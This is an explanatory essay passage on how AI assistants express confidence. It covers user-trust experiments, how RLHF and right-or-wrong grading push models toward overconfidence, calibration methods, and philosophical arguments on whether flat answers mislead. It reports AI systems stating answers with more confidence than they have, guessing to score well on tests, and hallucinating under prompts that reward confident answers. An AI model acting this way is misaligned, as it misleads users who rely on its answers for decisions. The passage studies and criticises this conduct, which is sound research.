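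In the fifth conversation, the assistant always disagreed with the student. It changed the student's mind 95% of the time if it had been right in all four earlier conversations, 80% if it had been right in half, and 61% if it had been wrong in all of them. Students in the last group rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7 afterwards, even though most of them had adopted its answer. The researchers had chosen a question that each student was very unsure about, so many students may have felt they had little to lose by switching. Even so, people do sometimes follow an assistant they consider unreliable.

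Whether people could tell a helpful assistant from an unhelpful one depended mostly on feedback. Across the experiments, people who got feedback accepted the helpful assistant's advice 67% of the time and the unhelpful one's 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people did not rely less on the unhelpful assistant. Trust also tended to start high and fall when people saw errors, instead of building gradually as the assistant performed well. In many everyday uses, people find out about errors late or never. The owner whose belt lasts another two years, for example, may never learn that the assistant was wrong.

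Trust can be hard to restore after a visible failure. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) found that people's trust in a robot on construction-style tasks dropped sharply when it failed. An apology improved their view of its communication more than their view of its competence. This suggests a disclaimer or an apology after a wrong answer wouldn't fully make up for an assistant having sounded sure.

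Jones and colleagues didn't compare hedged and confident wording, and the experiments that did were too short to show how wording affects trust over months of ordinary use. None of them measured whether users who prefer unhedged answers still prefer them after an error has cost them money. It is also unclear whom users blame for an error when they asked for the confident tone themselves. The witnesses in Tenney and colleagues' experiments chose how sure to sound, so their mistakes reflected on their judgement. A user who had turned hedging off might blame the setting, or might think the assistant should have expressed uncertainty anyway.

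## How training sets the tone, and what an instruction to sound confident changes

A user who turns hedging off overrides a tone that the assistant learned in training. In most models, hedging is weakly linked to uncertainty, partly because of how developers train them. It is also unclear whether telling an assistant to sound confident changes only its wording or also its answers.

### How assistants learn to sound sure

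An assistant starts as a base model, which learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of text. It picks up the writers' habits of hedging, which reflect what the writers knew, not what the model knows. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) asked four models to state their confidence as a percentage. Every figure was a multiple of five and most were between 80% and 100%, which suggests the models were imitating the way people talk about confidence.

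Developers then train the base model to follow instructions, and many add reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and scores new answers. The developers train the assistant to produce answers that score well.

If people prefer confident answers, this process passes that preference on to the model. Zhou and colleagues, who ran the trivia game with Marvin, also examined the choices people had made for RLHF and found a bias against uncertain wording. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), Leng, Huang and colleagues found a similar bias in reward models. They added a high confidence score (7 to 10 out of 10) to one copy of an answer and a low score (0 to 3) to another. The reward models consistently favoured the confident copy, even when people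 had rejected the answer. Models trained with RLHF also gave their own answers mostly high confidence scores, while earlier versions of the same models had used more of the scale.

One of the repairs that Leng and colleagues tried changes the reward itself:

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the reward for the answer without its confidence score, "average" is a running average of recent rewards, and s is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. If the model states 90% confidence, an answer one point better than average gains 0.8, and an answer one point worse loses 0.8. The worse answer would gain 0.6 if the model stated 20%. This fix, and another that retrained the reward model, improved the calibration of two small models while keeping their accuracy about the same or better. But the reward model can still score a false answer above average, and that answer would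 then get a higher reward if stated confidently.

### Why guessing pays

Tests of AI models can encourage overconfidence too. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model therefore scores best by always guessing, because even a 5% chance of a point is better than none. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, checked ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its grading scale could still rate "I don't know" below an answer containing a hallucination.

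Their remedy is to put a confidence target, t, in the instructions for each question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t ÷ (1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, then:

expected score from answering = p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

When p equals t, this comes to t − t, or zero, so answering and abstaining are equally good. Above t it pays to answer, and below t it pays to abstain. For the assistant that is 70% confident that the engine has a chain, the choice depends on the target:

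| Confidence target | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score for "chain" | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.70 | Answer |
| 50% | 1 | 0.40 | Answer |
| 75% | 3 | −0.20 | "I don't know" |
| 90% | 9 | −2.00 | "I don't know" |

(The paper prints a cost of 2 for the 75% target, but its formula gives 3.)

The target can also reflect what is at stake for a user. The car's owner should check the service schedule unless "chain" is more than 97.5% likely to be right, so they would need a target of 97.5%, at which a wrong answer loses 39 points. Kalai and colleagues think it impractical to match a test's penalties to real harms, because those differ between users. But a user could set their own target. Unlike "no hedging", the instruction "Answer only if you're at least 97% sure" tells the assistant what to do when it is unsure.

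This argument explains guessing better than it explains tone. If a grader accepts "probably a chain" as correct, the hedge doesn't change the model's score. Kalai and colleagues also didn't measure how much of the overconfidence in real models comes from grading.

There is more direct evidence from training. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, report that training with right-or-wrong rewards often makes models less well calibrated and more prone to wrong answers in subjects outside the training. They had models state a confidence with each answer and subtracted a Brier penalty from the reward:

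reward = correctness − (stated confidence − correctness)²

The new reward gives 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the square of the difference between that score and the model's stated confidence. A model with a 70% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.49 if it states 70% confidence, but only 0.40 if it states 100%. If the reward depended only on correctness, the average would be 0.70 whatever confidence the model stated. Training with the new reward improved both accuracy and calibration, so developers don't seem to have to choose between them.

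Developers may have little incentive to use such a reward while few people look at the results. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) examines the public reports on nine model families, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine gave results on many tests of ability and safety, but none gave a calibration score.

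### More accurate but worse calibrated

To measure what instruction training does to confidence, researchers need a model from before and after it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared base and trained versions of six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on multiple-choice questions. They gave the trained versions the questions both as plain text and in the chat format, which marks each passage as coming from the user or the assistant. These are the averages across the six models:

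| Version | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.1% | 0.06 |
| Trained, plain text | 71.8% | 0.19 |
| Trained, chat format | 72.9% | 0.22 |

Instruction training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and calibration error by 13.1 points. The chat format added 1.1 points of accuracy and 2.7 points of calibration error. The increase in error varied greatly between models. It rose only from 0.06 to 0.08 for the largest Llama model, but from 0.06 to 0.38 for the smallest Gemma. Some training recipes evidently harm calibration much less than others.

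These errors come from the probabilities the models gave to each option, before they put anything into words. If training had inflated an assistant's internal confidence, the assistant would therefore mislead its users even if its wording matched that confidence exactly.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that a model's confidence in an answer depends on whose answer it appears to be. They showed each model a question with one of the options as the answer, placed in either the assistant's turn or the user's, and asked how confident the model was in that answer. Depending on the measure of confidence, the same answer scored on average 16 to 27 percentage points higher when it appeared as the assistant's own. For GPT-5.2, the difference was 8 to 22 points.

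Only one of the four options could be right, so a model's confidence in all four should have added up to 100%. It added up to between 198% and 315% on average when the answers appeared as the assistant's own, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's. The researchers call this difference an ownership bias, and suggest that a model in effect treats any answer it gave as one it had good reason to give. But they had inserted the answers themselves, including many that the model would never have chosen. The model's confidence seems to depend on where the answer appears in the conversation rather than on whether the model came up with it.

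An assistant's confidence is most inflated when it judges an answer it has just written, such as "The engine has a chain." A developer could instead paste the answer into a new conversation as if the user had written it, and ask the assistant there how sure it is. In the main test, this lowered the average calibration error by 0.10 to 0.26.

### Is confidence only a manner of speaking?

If a confident tone is only a matter of wording, an assistant told to sound confident should give the same answers as before and decline to answer the same questions.

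Some evidence from inside the models supports this. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, found that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls how uncertain its wording sounds. Activity along this direction was only moderately correlated with how much the model's answers varied in meaning when it was asked the same question again. By adjusting this activity as the model answered, they cut confident hallucinations in short answers by about 30%, though that could reflect more hedging instead of fewer mistakes.

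A model's stated confidence can also change without a change in its accuracy. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, asked GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B to answer science questions as an expert, as a layman or as a randomly chosen person. The models' stated confidence was higher when they answered as experts and lower when they answered as laymen, but their accuracy was about the same. A user who tells an assistant "You are a world-class mechanic" to get a better answer about an engine may therefore get an answer that is more confident but no more accurate.

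The effect of an instruction depends on its wording. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* found almost no difference in accuracy, calibration or discrimination between "You are a confident GPT" and "You are a cautious GPT". *SteerConf* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found a clear effect from telling models what level of confidence to report. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-3.5 claimed 100% confidence in answers to a counting task that were right only half the time. Told to be very cautious and give most answers low confidence, it was right about 90% of the time when it claimed 100%, and about 10% of the time when it claimed 10%. Asking for caution therefore made the figures more informative, when it might have lowered them all equally. The opposite instruction, reproduced in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026), tells the model to "tend to give high confidence on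 almost all of the answers". Unsurprisingly, a model gives higher figures when told to.

Other evidence suggests that confident wording can change the answer. In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) followed trivia questions with one of 50 openings to a reply and let the model finish the sentence, as in "What is the capital of France? I think it's…" Across four sets of questions, GPT-3 was right 47% of the time on average after openings that expressed doubt and 40% after those that expressed certainty. On one of the sets, accuracy was 42% after "I'm certain it's" and 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's", but 63% with no opening.

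The difference came largely from verbs such as "know" and "realize", which presuppose that what follows is true. In a popular collection of training text, the researchers found that expressions of doubt tended to appear in answers on question-and-answer websites, while expressions of certainty tended to appear in questions. The model may therefore have been following these patterns, which have little to do with its confidence in an answer.

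These models are old, and the gap was already smaller in GPT-4, which was right 82% of the time after hedges and 79% after boosters. The experiment also used openings rather than instructions. But it points to a risk that still applies to any model that writes one word at a time. Starting with "It's definitely a" could affect which word follows, whereas in "A chain, definitely" the model has already written the answer before it adds the booster.

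Asking for a particular persona can change even more of an answer's content. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models on the same tasks with and without a persona. The personas added expert detail, but they made every model worse at following instructions exactly, by 17 to 30 percentage points. They also led to more unsupported specific claims about the real world. The study covers personas in general, so it can't show what a request for confidence alone would do, but it suggests that "answer like a blunt expert" is a riskier way to ask for fewer hedges than "leave out filler".

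An instruction can also change whether the assistant answers at all. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 3 27B could decline to answer. With no set threshold, it generally answered unless its confidence was below about 39%. When the researchers set a threshold, it abstained more often as the threshold rose and as its confidence fell. So a model can adjust how often it abstains, and a user who says "just give me an answer" may unknowingly be lowering the threshold to zero.

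Researchers have used much the same instruction to make models hallucinate on purpose. *Steering at the Source* (2026) uses prompts to produce several undesirable personas, including a "hallucination" persona, for which one prompt includes the line "It's better to provide a confident response than to say you don't know." Many users who ask for no hedging would probably agree with that line.

Few studies directly test a plain "no hedging" instruction on current models. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) includes a persona told not to hedge, but the persona is also told to take every request at face value and to risk being too forthcoming, so any effect could come from those instructions instead. A better test would change only the request about tone. *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes such a test for models that read images.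 It uses five increasingly forceful prompts about something that isn't in the picture and counts any answer that says it is there as a hallucination.

Such a test would have to track abstentions separately, because total accuracy counts them the same as wrong answers. Suppose an assistant normally answers 80 of 100 questions, 68 of them correctly, and says "I don't know" to the other 20. With hedging off, it gives the same 80 answers and guesses on the other 20, getting 8 right. Its correct answers rise from 68 to 76, so an ordinary test would show an improvement. But its wrong answers double from 12 to 24, and the share of its answers that are right falls from 85% to 76%.

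Models can change how confident they sound without becoming more or less accurate, at least on questions they have to answer. When they are free to decline to answer or add detail, instructions about confidence and character can change what they say, so the evidence so far doesn't support treating confidence as purely a matter of tone.

### Deciding the answer before choosing the words

A developer can reduce this risk by having the assistant decide whether to answer, what to say and how confident it is before it sees any instruction about tone. A second step would then word the result as the user prefers, without changing the answer.

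The confidence estimate should also be kept separate from the answer. Xu and colleagues, who tested the expert persona, asked GPT-4o to look at ten questions and predict how many it could answer correctly, then asked for the answers separately. On a set of hard factual questions, the usual method of asking for both together produced 87% confidence and 31% accuracy. Asking separately produced 25% confidence and 36% accuracy. But this method gives one prediction for all ten questions, so it can't show which answers need a hedge.

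*SteerConf* turns the effect of tone instructions into a way of measuring confidence. The model answers the same question five times, under instructions that range from very cautious to very confident. The final figure is:

confidence = average stated confidence × share giving the most common answer × steadiness

The final figure is the model's average stated confidence, multiplied by the share of responses that give the most common answer and by the steadiness of the stated confidence. Steadiness is 1 ÷ (1 + standard deviation ÷ average), so it is 1 if the stated confidence never changes. Suppose the model states 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 100%, and gives the same answer four times out of five. Its average confidence is 80% and its steadiness is about 0.85, so the final figure is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.85, or about 54%. If it had stated 80% and given the same answer under every instruction, the final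 figure would have been 80%. The method therefore lowers the final figure when a change of tone changes the answer. For GPT-4, it cut the average calibration error from 0.23 to 0.16.

Prompting the model to reflect on its own uncertainty as it writes takes fewer resources than training. This is called metacognitive prompting, after metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. Liu and colleagues compared MetaFaith, a 2025 version, with their own training method, reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback (RLMF).

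In RLMF, a model writes several answers to the same question and gives each sentence a confidence score. The training program checks each score against how consistently the model makes that claim when asked again. The share of sentences with a close enough match is the answer's actual faithfulness. The model also has to predict that share, and the program works out how good the prediction was:

Z = 1 − (predicted faithfulness − actual faithfulness)²

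If 8 of 10 sentences match, the actual figure is 0.8. A prediction of 0.6 gives a Z of 0.96, and a prediction of 0.1 gives 0.51. When an answer is more faithful than the average for its group, the program multiplies its lead over that average by 1 + Z, which is 1.96 for the first prediction and 1.51 for the second. The model therefore learns most from faithful answers that it correctly judged to be faithful. Separate rewards for correct answers and good calibration discourage it from becoming faithful at the expense of accuracy.

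After training on 2,000 questions from a single dataset, the researchers tested the models on ten. The table gives average faithfulness (cMFG*) and accuracy:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: faithfulness | Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy | Qwen3 8B: faithfulness | Qwen3 8B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special method | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| MetaFaith prompting | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
| Reinforcement learning without Z | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
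| RLMF, numerical scores | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |
| RLMF, scores rewritten as hedges | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

MetaFaith made the wording somewhat more faithful but lowered both models' accuracy by a few points, which is further evidence that instructions about expressing confidence can affect the answers. RLMF improved faithfulness much more without lowering accuracy. Including Z mattered most for Qwen, which became slightly less faithful without it. But after RLMF, Llama's internal confidence was a poorer guide to accuracy than after training without Z, with a Brier score of 0.26 against 0.20.

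The last row matters most for a hedging switch, because accuracy stayed the same when a separate model turned the scores into hedges. Yeh and colleagues tested a similar approach, rewriting with a dictionary of hedges, but here the first model had already learned to give faithful scores. People preferred the new wording to that of an earlier training method about 96% of the time for qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness.

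A developer could use the same two steps to offer hedge-free answers. The first step would produce "chain, 70%", and the second would write "The engine has a timing chain" for a user who had turned hedging off. The app could keep the 70% and show it if the user tapped the sentence. The instruction would then affect only the wording, and the assistant would still abstain on the same questions.

When better training makes hedges more reliable, users lose more information by turning them off.

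Liu and colleagues tested a rewriter that adds hedges. A rewriter that removes them could make different mistakes, such as deleting an "about" or a "probably" that is part of the answer. Before offering a setting that turns hedging off, a developer would need to compare the claims in the original and rewritten answers as well as their tone.

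## Whether a flat statement claims more confidence than the speaker has

Suppose an assistant is 70% sure of its answer about the used car and says "The engine has a timing chain." The argument that this answer is dishonest has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A flat statement presents the speaker as knowing the claim, or at least as highly confident in it.
2. The assistant is only moderately confident.
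3. It is dishonest to present more confidence than one has.
4. So the flat statement is dishonest.

The conclusion follows from the three premises, but philosophers dispute all of them. A user's request for flat answers may also affect the verdict, but only if the argument has some force.

### What readers can infer from a flat statement

Philosophers call stating something as true "assertion", and many think a rule governs it. In Timothy Williamson's version, from 2000, people must assert a claim only if they know it. Benton and van Elswyk explain that he compares asserting with giving orders. Anyone who gives an order presents themselves as having the authority to give it. Similarly, anyone who asserts a claim presents themselves as knowing it, because knowledge is what gives someone the authority to assert it.

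The main evidence that a flat statement claims knowledge is that it sounds absurd to make one and then deny believing or knowing it. In 1942 the philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that it is absurd to say "I went to the pictures last Tuesday, but I don't believe that I did," although both halves could be true. "Jane left the party, but I don't know that she did" is odd in the same way. Adding a hedge removes the problem, as in "Jane, I believe, left the party, but I don't know that she did." Benton and van Elswyk infer that speakers who hedge claim something weaker than knowledge, and so take on less responsibility for being right. In *Hedging in discourse*, van Elswyk treats a plain sentence as a signal that the speaker knows what it says, unless a hedge overrides that signal. On this view, an assistant can overstate its knowledge just by leaving out "probably".

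Other philosophers prefer different standards. Some require only belief. Jennifer Lackey requires that it be reasonable for the speaker to believe the claim, even if they don't. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a person on a glass skywalk who has seen good inspection results and crossed safely many times, but still expects the glass to give way. On Lackey's rule, this person can properly say that the skywalk is safe. Vollet, in *Certainty and Assertion*, requires certainty, a stricter standard than knowledge, although what counts as certain varies with the context. A few philosophers think people may sometimes flatly state a best guess that they consider less than 50% likely.

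Whether an assistant that is 70% confident in a claim overstates its confidence by stating it flatly depends on whether a flat statement conveys certainty, knowledge or only belief. The assistant isn't certain and probably doesn't know the claim is true, but many people would say they believe something they consider 70% likely. If a flat statement conveys only belief, the assistant hasn't overstated its confidence.

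Sanford Goldberg suggests a way to reconcile some of these views. Knowledge is the usual standard for a flat statement, but the standard can rise or fall with what the people talking can reasonably take for granted, including how much they need the information and how good it is likely to be. Nobody can know who will win tomorrow's baseball game, so someone who says "The Cubs will win" needn't be claiming to know. But a mechanic can find out what is in an engine, and an owner deciding whether to skip a belt job needs the right answer. The assistant therefore claims more when it says the same flat sentence to this owner than to someone who is just curious.

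Some philosophers deny that assertion is essentially about the speaker's state of mind. John MacFarlane holds that asserting something means committing oneself to defend it. People don't normally make that commitment unless they believe what they're saying, so a flat statement suggests belief only as a side effect. Benton and van Elswyk object that this makes hedging hard to explain, because "I think" weakens the speaker's commitment by revealing how much the speaker knows. The objection seems sound, but the argument about honesty doesn't depend on it, because suggesting a belief can mislead a reader even when it is a side effect.

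Knowledge also differs from high confidence. Someone with one of 1,000 raffle tickets can be 99.9% sure it will lose without knowing that it will. Similarly, an assistant can be 99% sure that an engine has a chain, but it doesn't know this if the engine has a belt. Its answer would be an honest mistake. Honesty therefore depends on how confident the speaker seems, not on whether the speaker knows.

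Paul Grice's theory of conversation explains how a missing hedge can suggest confidence. Grice thought that people in a conversation expect each other to cooperate, which Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, sums up as being informative, knowledgeable, relevant and clear. A cooperative speaker would mention a doubt that mattered to the owner, so if the assistant mentions none, the owner infers that it has none. This inference is stronger if the assistant wrote "probably" in its last answer but not in this one, and much weaker if the owner knows that the assistant never hedges.

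In the trivia game with Marvin, players relied on answers that began "It's…" about as often as on those that began "I'm certain it's…". At least in that setting, people treated a missing hedge as a sign of confidence.

### Whether a language model can be confident

Researchers measure an assistant's internal confidence as a number, such as the share of its answers that agree when it is asked the same question repeatedly. A person who is 70% sure has what philosophers call a credence, a state of mind that also affects what they do. Keeling and Street (2024) argue in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that researchers generally mean "confidence" literally when they apply it to models. Keeling and Street think it plausible that models have credences, but find the evidence inconclusive.

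They also doubt that the usual measurements would reveal a model's credences even if it had them. A model picks each word by a weighted lottery, so it may state a different percentage each time someone asks. Counting repeated answers gets around this, but the counts depend on settings that the user or developer chooses. One of these is the temperature, T, which controls how strongly the lottery favours likely words. If a model has only two options, with scores x₁ and x₂, the probability of choosing the first is:

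p₁ = e^(x₁ ÷ T) ÷ (e^(x₁ ÷ T) + e^(x₂ ÷ T))

Suppose the model answers "chain" 70% of the time at a temperature of 1. It would answer "chain" 84% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and 60% of the time at 2, although it has learned nothing new about the engine. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, which is typically 1, and letting the model choose from all possible words instead of a shortlist. They say that even then, nobody has explained how a model's credences would reliably show up in the spread of its answers.

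More recent evidence suggests that models do have something like confidence that affects what they do. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, GPT-4o answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions, and the researchers recorded its confidence in each answer. They then repeated the questions with an extra option to abstain and told the model to be careful. Its earlier confidence was a much better predictor of whether it would abstain than the question's difficulty was. At about 77% confidence, it was equally likely to answer or abstain, so under these instructions it would usually have abstained at 70%.

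The researchers also changed the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B. When they pushed it towards a pattern linked to low confidence, it abstained on 66.5% of questions, and when they pushed it the other way, it abstained on 7.0%. This is good evidence that an internal state functions partly as a credence. But the researchers found the pattern by comparing cases where the model strongly favoured an answer over abstaining with cases where it barely did. The pattern may therefore partly reflect readiness to answer rather than confidence that the answer is true.

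An assistant overstates its confidence when its wording implies that an answer is more likely to be right than its internal state indicates. That internal state doesn't have to be exactly like a human's degree of belief.

### Whether an assistant asserts anything

If an assistant isn't asserting anything, it can't make a dishonest assertion. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) take the most sceptical view in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, arguing that a model's words could have literal meaning only if the model had certain intentions, which it plausibly can't have. Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, argues that models can't assert because they can't understand other minds.

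In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that a speaker can assert something only if its outputs have the function of describing things and the people it deals with can sanction it. They accept that training for correctness may give a model's outputs this function, but argue that people still can't sanction the model. Almotahari objects that language models can't be cooperative speakers and therefore can't assert. When people pass on knowledge by asserting it, they care about getting things right for the listener, which is a form of respect that the listener ought to return. Almotahari argues that nobody owes language models this respect.

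On the other side, Freiman and Miller, whom Almotahari quotes, ask why an airport announcement should be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does, since passengers learn the same thing from it in the same way. Other philosophers look for a middle position. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) argues that a chatbot's sentences can be true or false, without assuming that the chatbot performs a speech act. Mallory's *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023) treats conversations with chatbots as a kind of make-believe from which people can still learn about the world.

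The way models handle Moore's sentences doesn't settle the matter either. Zheng and colleagues tested 12 models and found that they generally recognised the sentences as odd. They were much more willing to accept them when the speaker was only reading from a worksheet, which is right, since reading aloud isn't asserting. When the researchers asked what the models themselves could say in various situations, the models chose what they believed, even if the evidence was against it. But they didn't apply the same rule when interpreting other speakers. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned the paradox "as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers".

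Even if assistants don't assert anything, they can give users a false impression. A fuel gauge that reads "full" when the tank is half empty isn't dishonest, but a manufacturer that knowingly sold it would be. An assistant's developer might be in a similar position. Butlin and Viebahn discuss the possibility that AI systems produce assertions on behalf of people. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, objects that this still leaves a gap in responsibility, so either chatbots don't really speak or we need a broader idea of responsibility.

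The company decided how its assistant would word answers it is 70% sure of, even though nobody there decided to tell this owner that the engine has a chain. The company can be honest or dishonest in choosing that wording, so the argument still applies to the company even if the assistant itself can't be dishonest.

### Lying, misleading and indifference to truth

A speaker can be dishonest without lying. In Marsili's overview, *Lying and Insincerity*, a student tells the dean, "Yesterday, the professor was sober during his lecture." This is true, but the student wants the dean to think the professor is usually drunk. Philosophers such as Jennifer Saul distinguish lying from merely misleading. On the usual view, liars explicitly say something they believe to be false, while people can mislead with a true sentence that suggests something false.

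Don Fallis proposed in 2009 that people can lie only where Grice's demand for truthfulness applies. This explains why novelists aren't liars, but Marsili notes that it doesn't distinguish lying from irony. An ordinary question about an engine clearly calls for a truthful answer, so the assistant can't be excused on the same grounds as a novelist.

"The engine has a timing chain" is a statement about the engine, and the assistant considers it more likely true than false. If the sentence overstates the assistant's confidence, it does so only by implication, so on the usual view it is at most misleading.

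Marsili, in *Lying and Certainty*, reaches a similar verdict by asking how sure a speaker has to be that a claim is false before stating it counts as a lie. The example is a politician who says that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction. A politician who is certain that it has none is lying. One who is 75% sure that it has them is not lying, although the flat statement may mislead people about how sure the politician is. Marsili draws the line at even odds:

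a statement can be a lie only if confidence that it is false > confidence that it is true

Thomas Carson considered counting a statement as a lie only if the speaker thinks it is at least "probably false". If "probably" means 75%, a politician who says there are weapons while 60% sure there are none would not be lying. Carson's other proposal requires only that the speaker not believe the claim, which would also count people as liars if they had no idea whether their claim was true.

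Marsili also argues that insincerity comes in degrees, an idea from *Lying as a scalar phenomenon* (Marsili 2014). The degree depends partly on the gap between how sure a speaker is and how sure they sound. The third premise is therefore too broad, since everyone occasionally sounds slightly surer than they are. A more plausible version is that it is dishonest to knowingly present *significantly* more confidence than one has.

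Speakers can also be at fault when they neither know nor care whether what they say is true. Harry Frankfurt called this kind of talk "bullshit". Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth to hide it, a bullshitter says whatever will make the right impression.

### The "polite liar"

DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, applies Frankfurt's idea to AI assistants, arguing that raters' bias towards fluent, confident answers teaches assistants to sound as if they know things whatever the evidence. In one example, an assistant gives 50 trivia answers, each with 70% confidence, and gets 35 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. But it words every answer as "The answer is X", so its users don't learn that it was unsure. DeVilling concludes that a calibrated assistant can still mislead, which is correct if readers take flat statements as a sign of high confidence.

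DeVilling's comparison with a doctor is less convincing. In it, a doctor who is 60% sure of a diagnosis tells the patient "You definitely have X." The doctor clearly claims too much by saying "definitely". The assistant in the trivia example used no such word, and philosophers dispute whether plain sentences like the assistant's also claim too much.

The word "liar" doesn't fit either, because an answer the assistant is 70% sure of is not a lie on Marsili's test. DeVilling goes too far even in calling the problem indifference to truth rather than deception. DeVilling claims that truth plays no part in what training rewards, but developers also train models on whether their answers are right. GPT-4o's confidence also affected whether it answered. An assistant like this is indifferent to truth mainly in its tone, which is a narrower fault than Frankfurt had in mind.

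DeVilling proposes a ratio for judging an assistant's wording:

Φ = expressed confidence ÷ support from the evidence

A Φ near 1 means the wording fits the evidence. If a flat answer sounds 98% sure but the evidence supports only 70%, Φ is 1.4. DeVilling admits that nobody has a reliable way to measure how much confidence the evidence supports, which is the ratio's denominator. Even with a reliable measure, Φ wouldn't measure honesty alone, because a confidently wrong model would get a high Φ even if its wording accurately reported its confidence.

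### Hedging a claim one is sure of

An assistant can also express too little confidence. If it is 99% sure that the engine has a chain and says "It's possibly a chain," it misreports its confidence, as does an assistant that hides its doubt. Benton and van Elswyk note that it is odd to say "Jane, I believe, left the party; indeed, I know that she did." The hedge implies that the speaker doesn't know, and the rest of the sentence contradicts that.

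Yona and colleagues' faithfulness score penalises overstating and understating confidence equally, but Marsili thinks overstating is usually worse. Suppose a speaker is 75% sure and could say either "certainly", which conveys 100%, or "perhaps", which conveys 50%. Both words are off by 25 points, but "certainly" seems more dishonest because it commits the speaker more strongly to the claim. A sentence with "perhaps" may be too weak to count as an assertion, in which case it can't be a lie.

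But a speaker can use a hedge to deceive. Marsili discusses what Roy Sorensen calls "knowledge-lies", which are meant only to make someone less sure of the truth. In one example, Pietro is about to post a winning lottery ticket, and Luca gives him a different address. Luca doesn't expect Pietro to believe it, only to go and check, which will give Luca a chance to steal the ticket. Similarly, a mechanic who is certain that an engine has a chain could say "It might have a belt" to sell the owner an inspection.

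A company that tells its assistant to hedge everything to avoid blame for errors is knowingly letting the assistant misreport its confidence. An assistant that hedges out of habit isn't doing so to avoid blame.

### The timing-belt answer at three levels of confidence

Suppose the assistant says "The engine has a timing chain" and the owner takes this to mean that it is 98% sure. What is wrong with the answer, if anything, depends on the assistant's actual confidence:

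| Confidence in "chain" | Does the assistant know it? | Is it a lie on Marsili's test? | Does it overstate confidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Possibly, if it is true and well supported | No | Slightly |
| 70% | Probably not | No | Substantially |
| 40% | No | Yes, if deliberate | Yes, and it favours the less likely option |

Few people would call the flat answer dishonest at 95% confidence, but it could still lead this owner to a bad decision. On the earlier figures, skipping the belt job has an expected loss of $40 at 95% confidence but only $16 at 98%, and checking the service schedule costs $20 worth of time. The owner should therefore check at 95%, but could take the flat answer to mean there's no need. If Goldberg is right that the standard rises with the listener's needs, the assistant should mention its remaining doubt to this owner, but need not do so for someone who is just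 curious.

At 70%, the expected loss is $240, so the owner is much more seriously misinformed. The answer isn't a lie, but it is misleading if the assistant, or the company behind it, could have expected the owner to take it as near-certain. Adding "probably" would have prevented the misunderstanding, so leaving it out is hard to defend unless the owner already knows not to take flat answers as near-certain.

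If the assistant is 40% confident that the engine has a chain, it considers a belt more likely, since the engine has one or the other. Knowingly telling the owner that the engine has a chain would then be a lie by Marsili's test. But a model that picks its answer at random, weighted by its confidence, would say "chain" about 40 times in 100, and such an answer is more like a slip of the tongue. The charge of lying is much stronger if the assistant says "chain" because the owner seems to be hoping for one.

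When a question has more than two possible answers, even the best guess can be less than 50% likely. DeVilling imagines a model that is asked what caused the Bronze Age collapse. It assigns 40% to invasions by the Sea Peoples, 30% to climate change, 20% to "systems collapse" and 10% to other theories. If it flatly states that the Sea Peoples caused the collapse, it gives its best answer, but that answer is probably false by its own estimate. Under Marsili's test, this would be a lie if the model did it knowingly, though philosophers with the most permissive view of assertion might allow it. The model could instead say "My best guess is the Sea Peoples", which gives the same answer without claiming that it is true.

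## Whether the user's own request removes the deception

An assistant that is 70% sure and flatly answers "chain" misleads an owner who takes flat answers as near-certain. But an owner who told the assistant to stop hedging may not take them that way. This suggests a defence of hedge-free answers:

1. To deceive people is to cause them to believe something false without their agreement.
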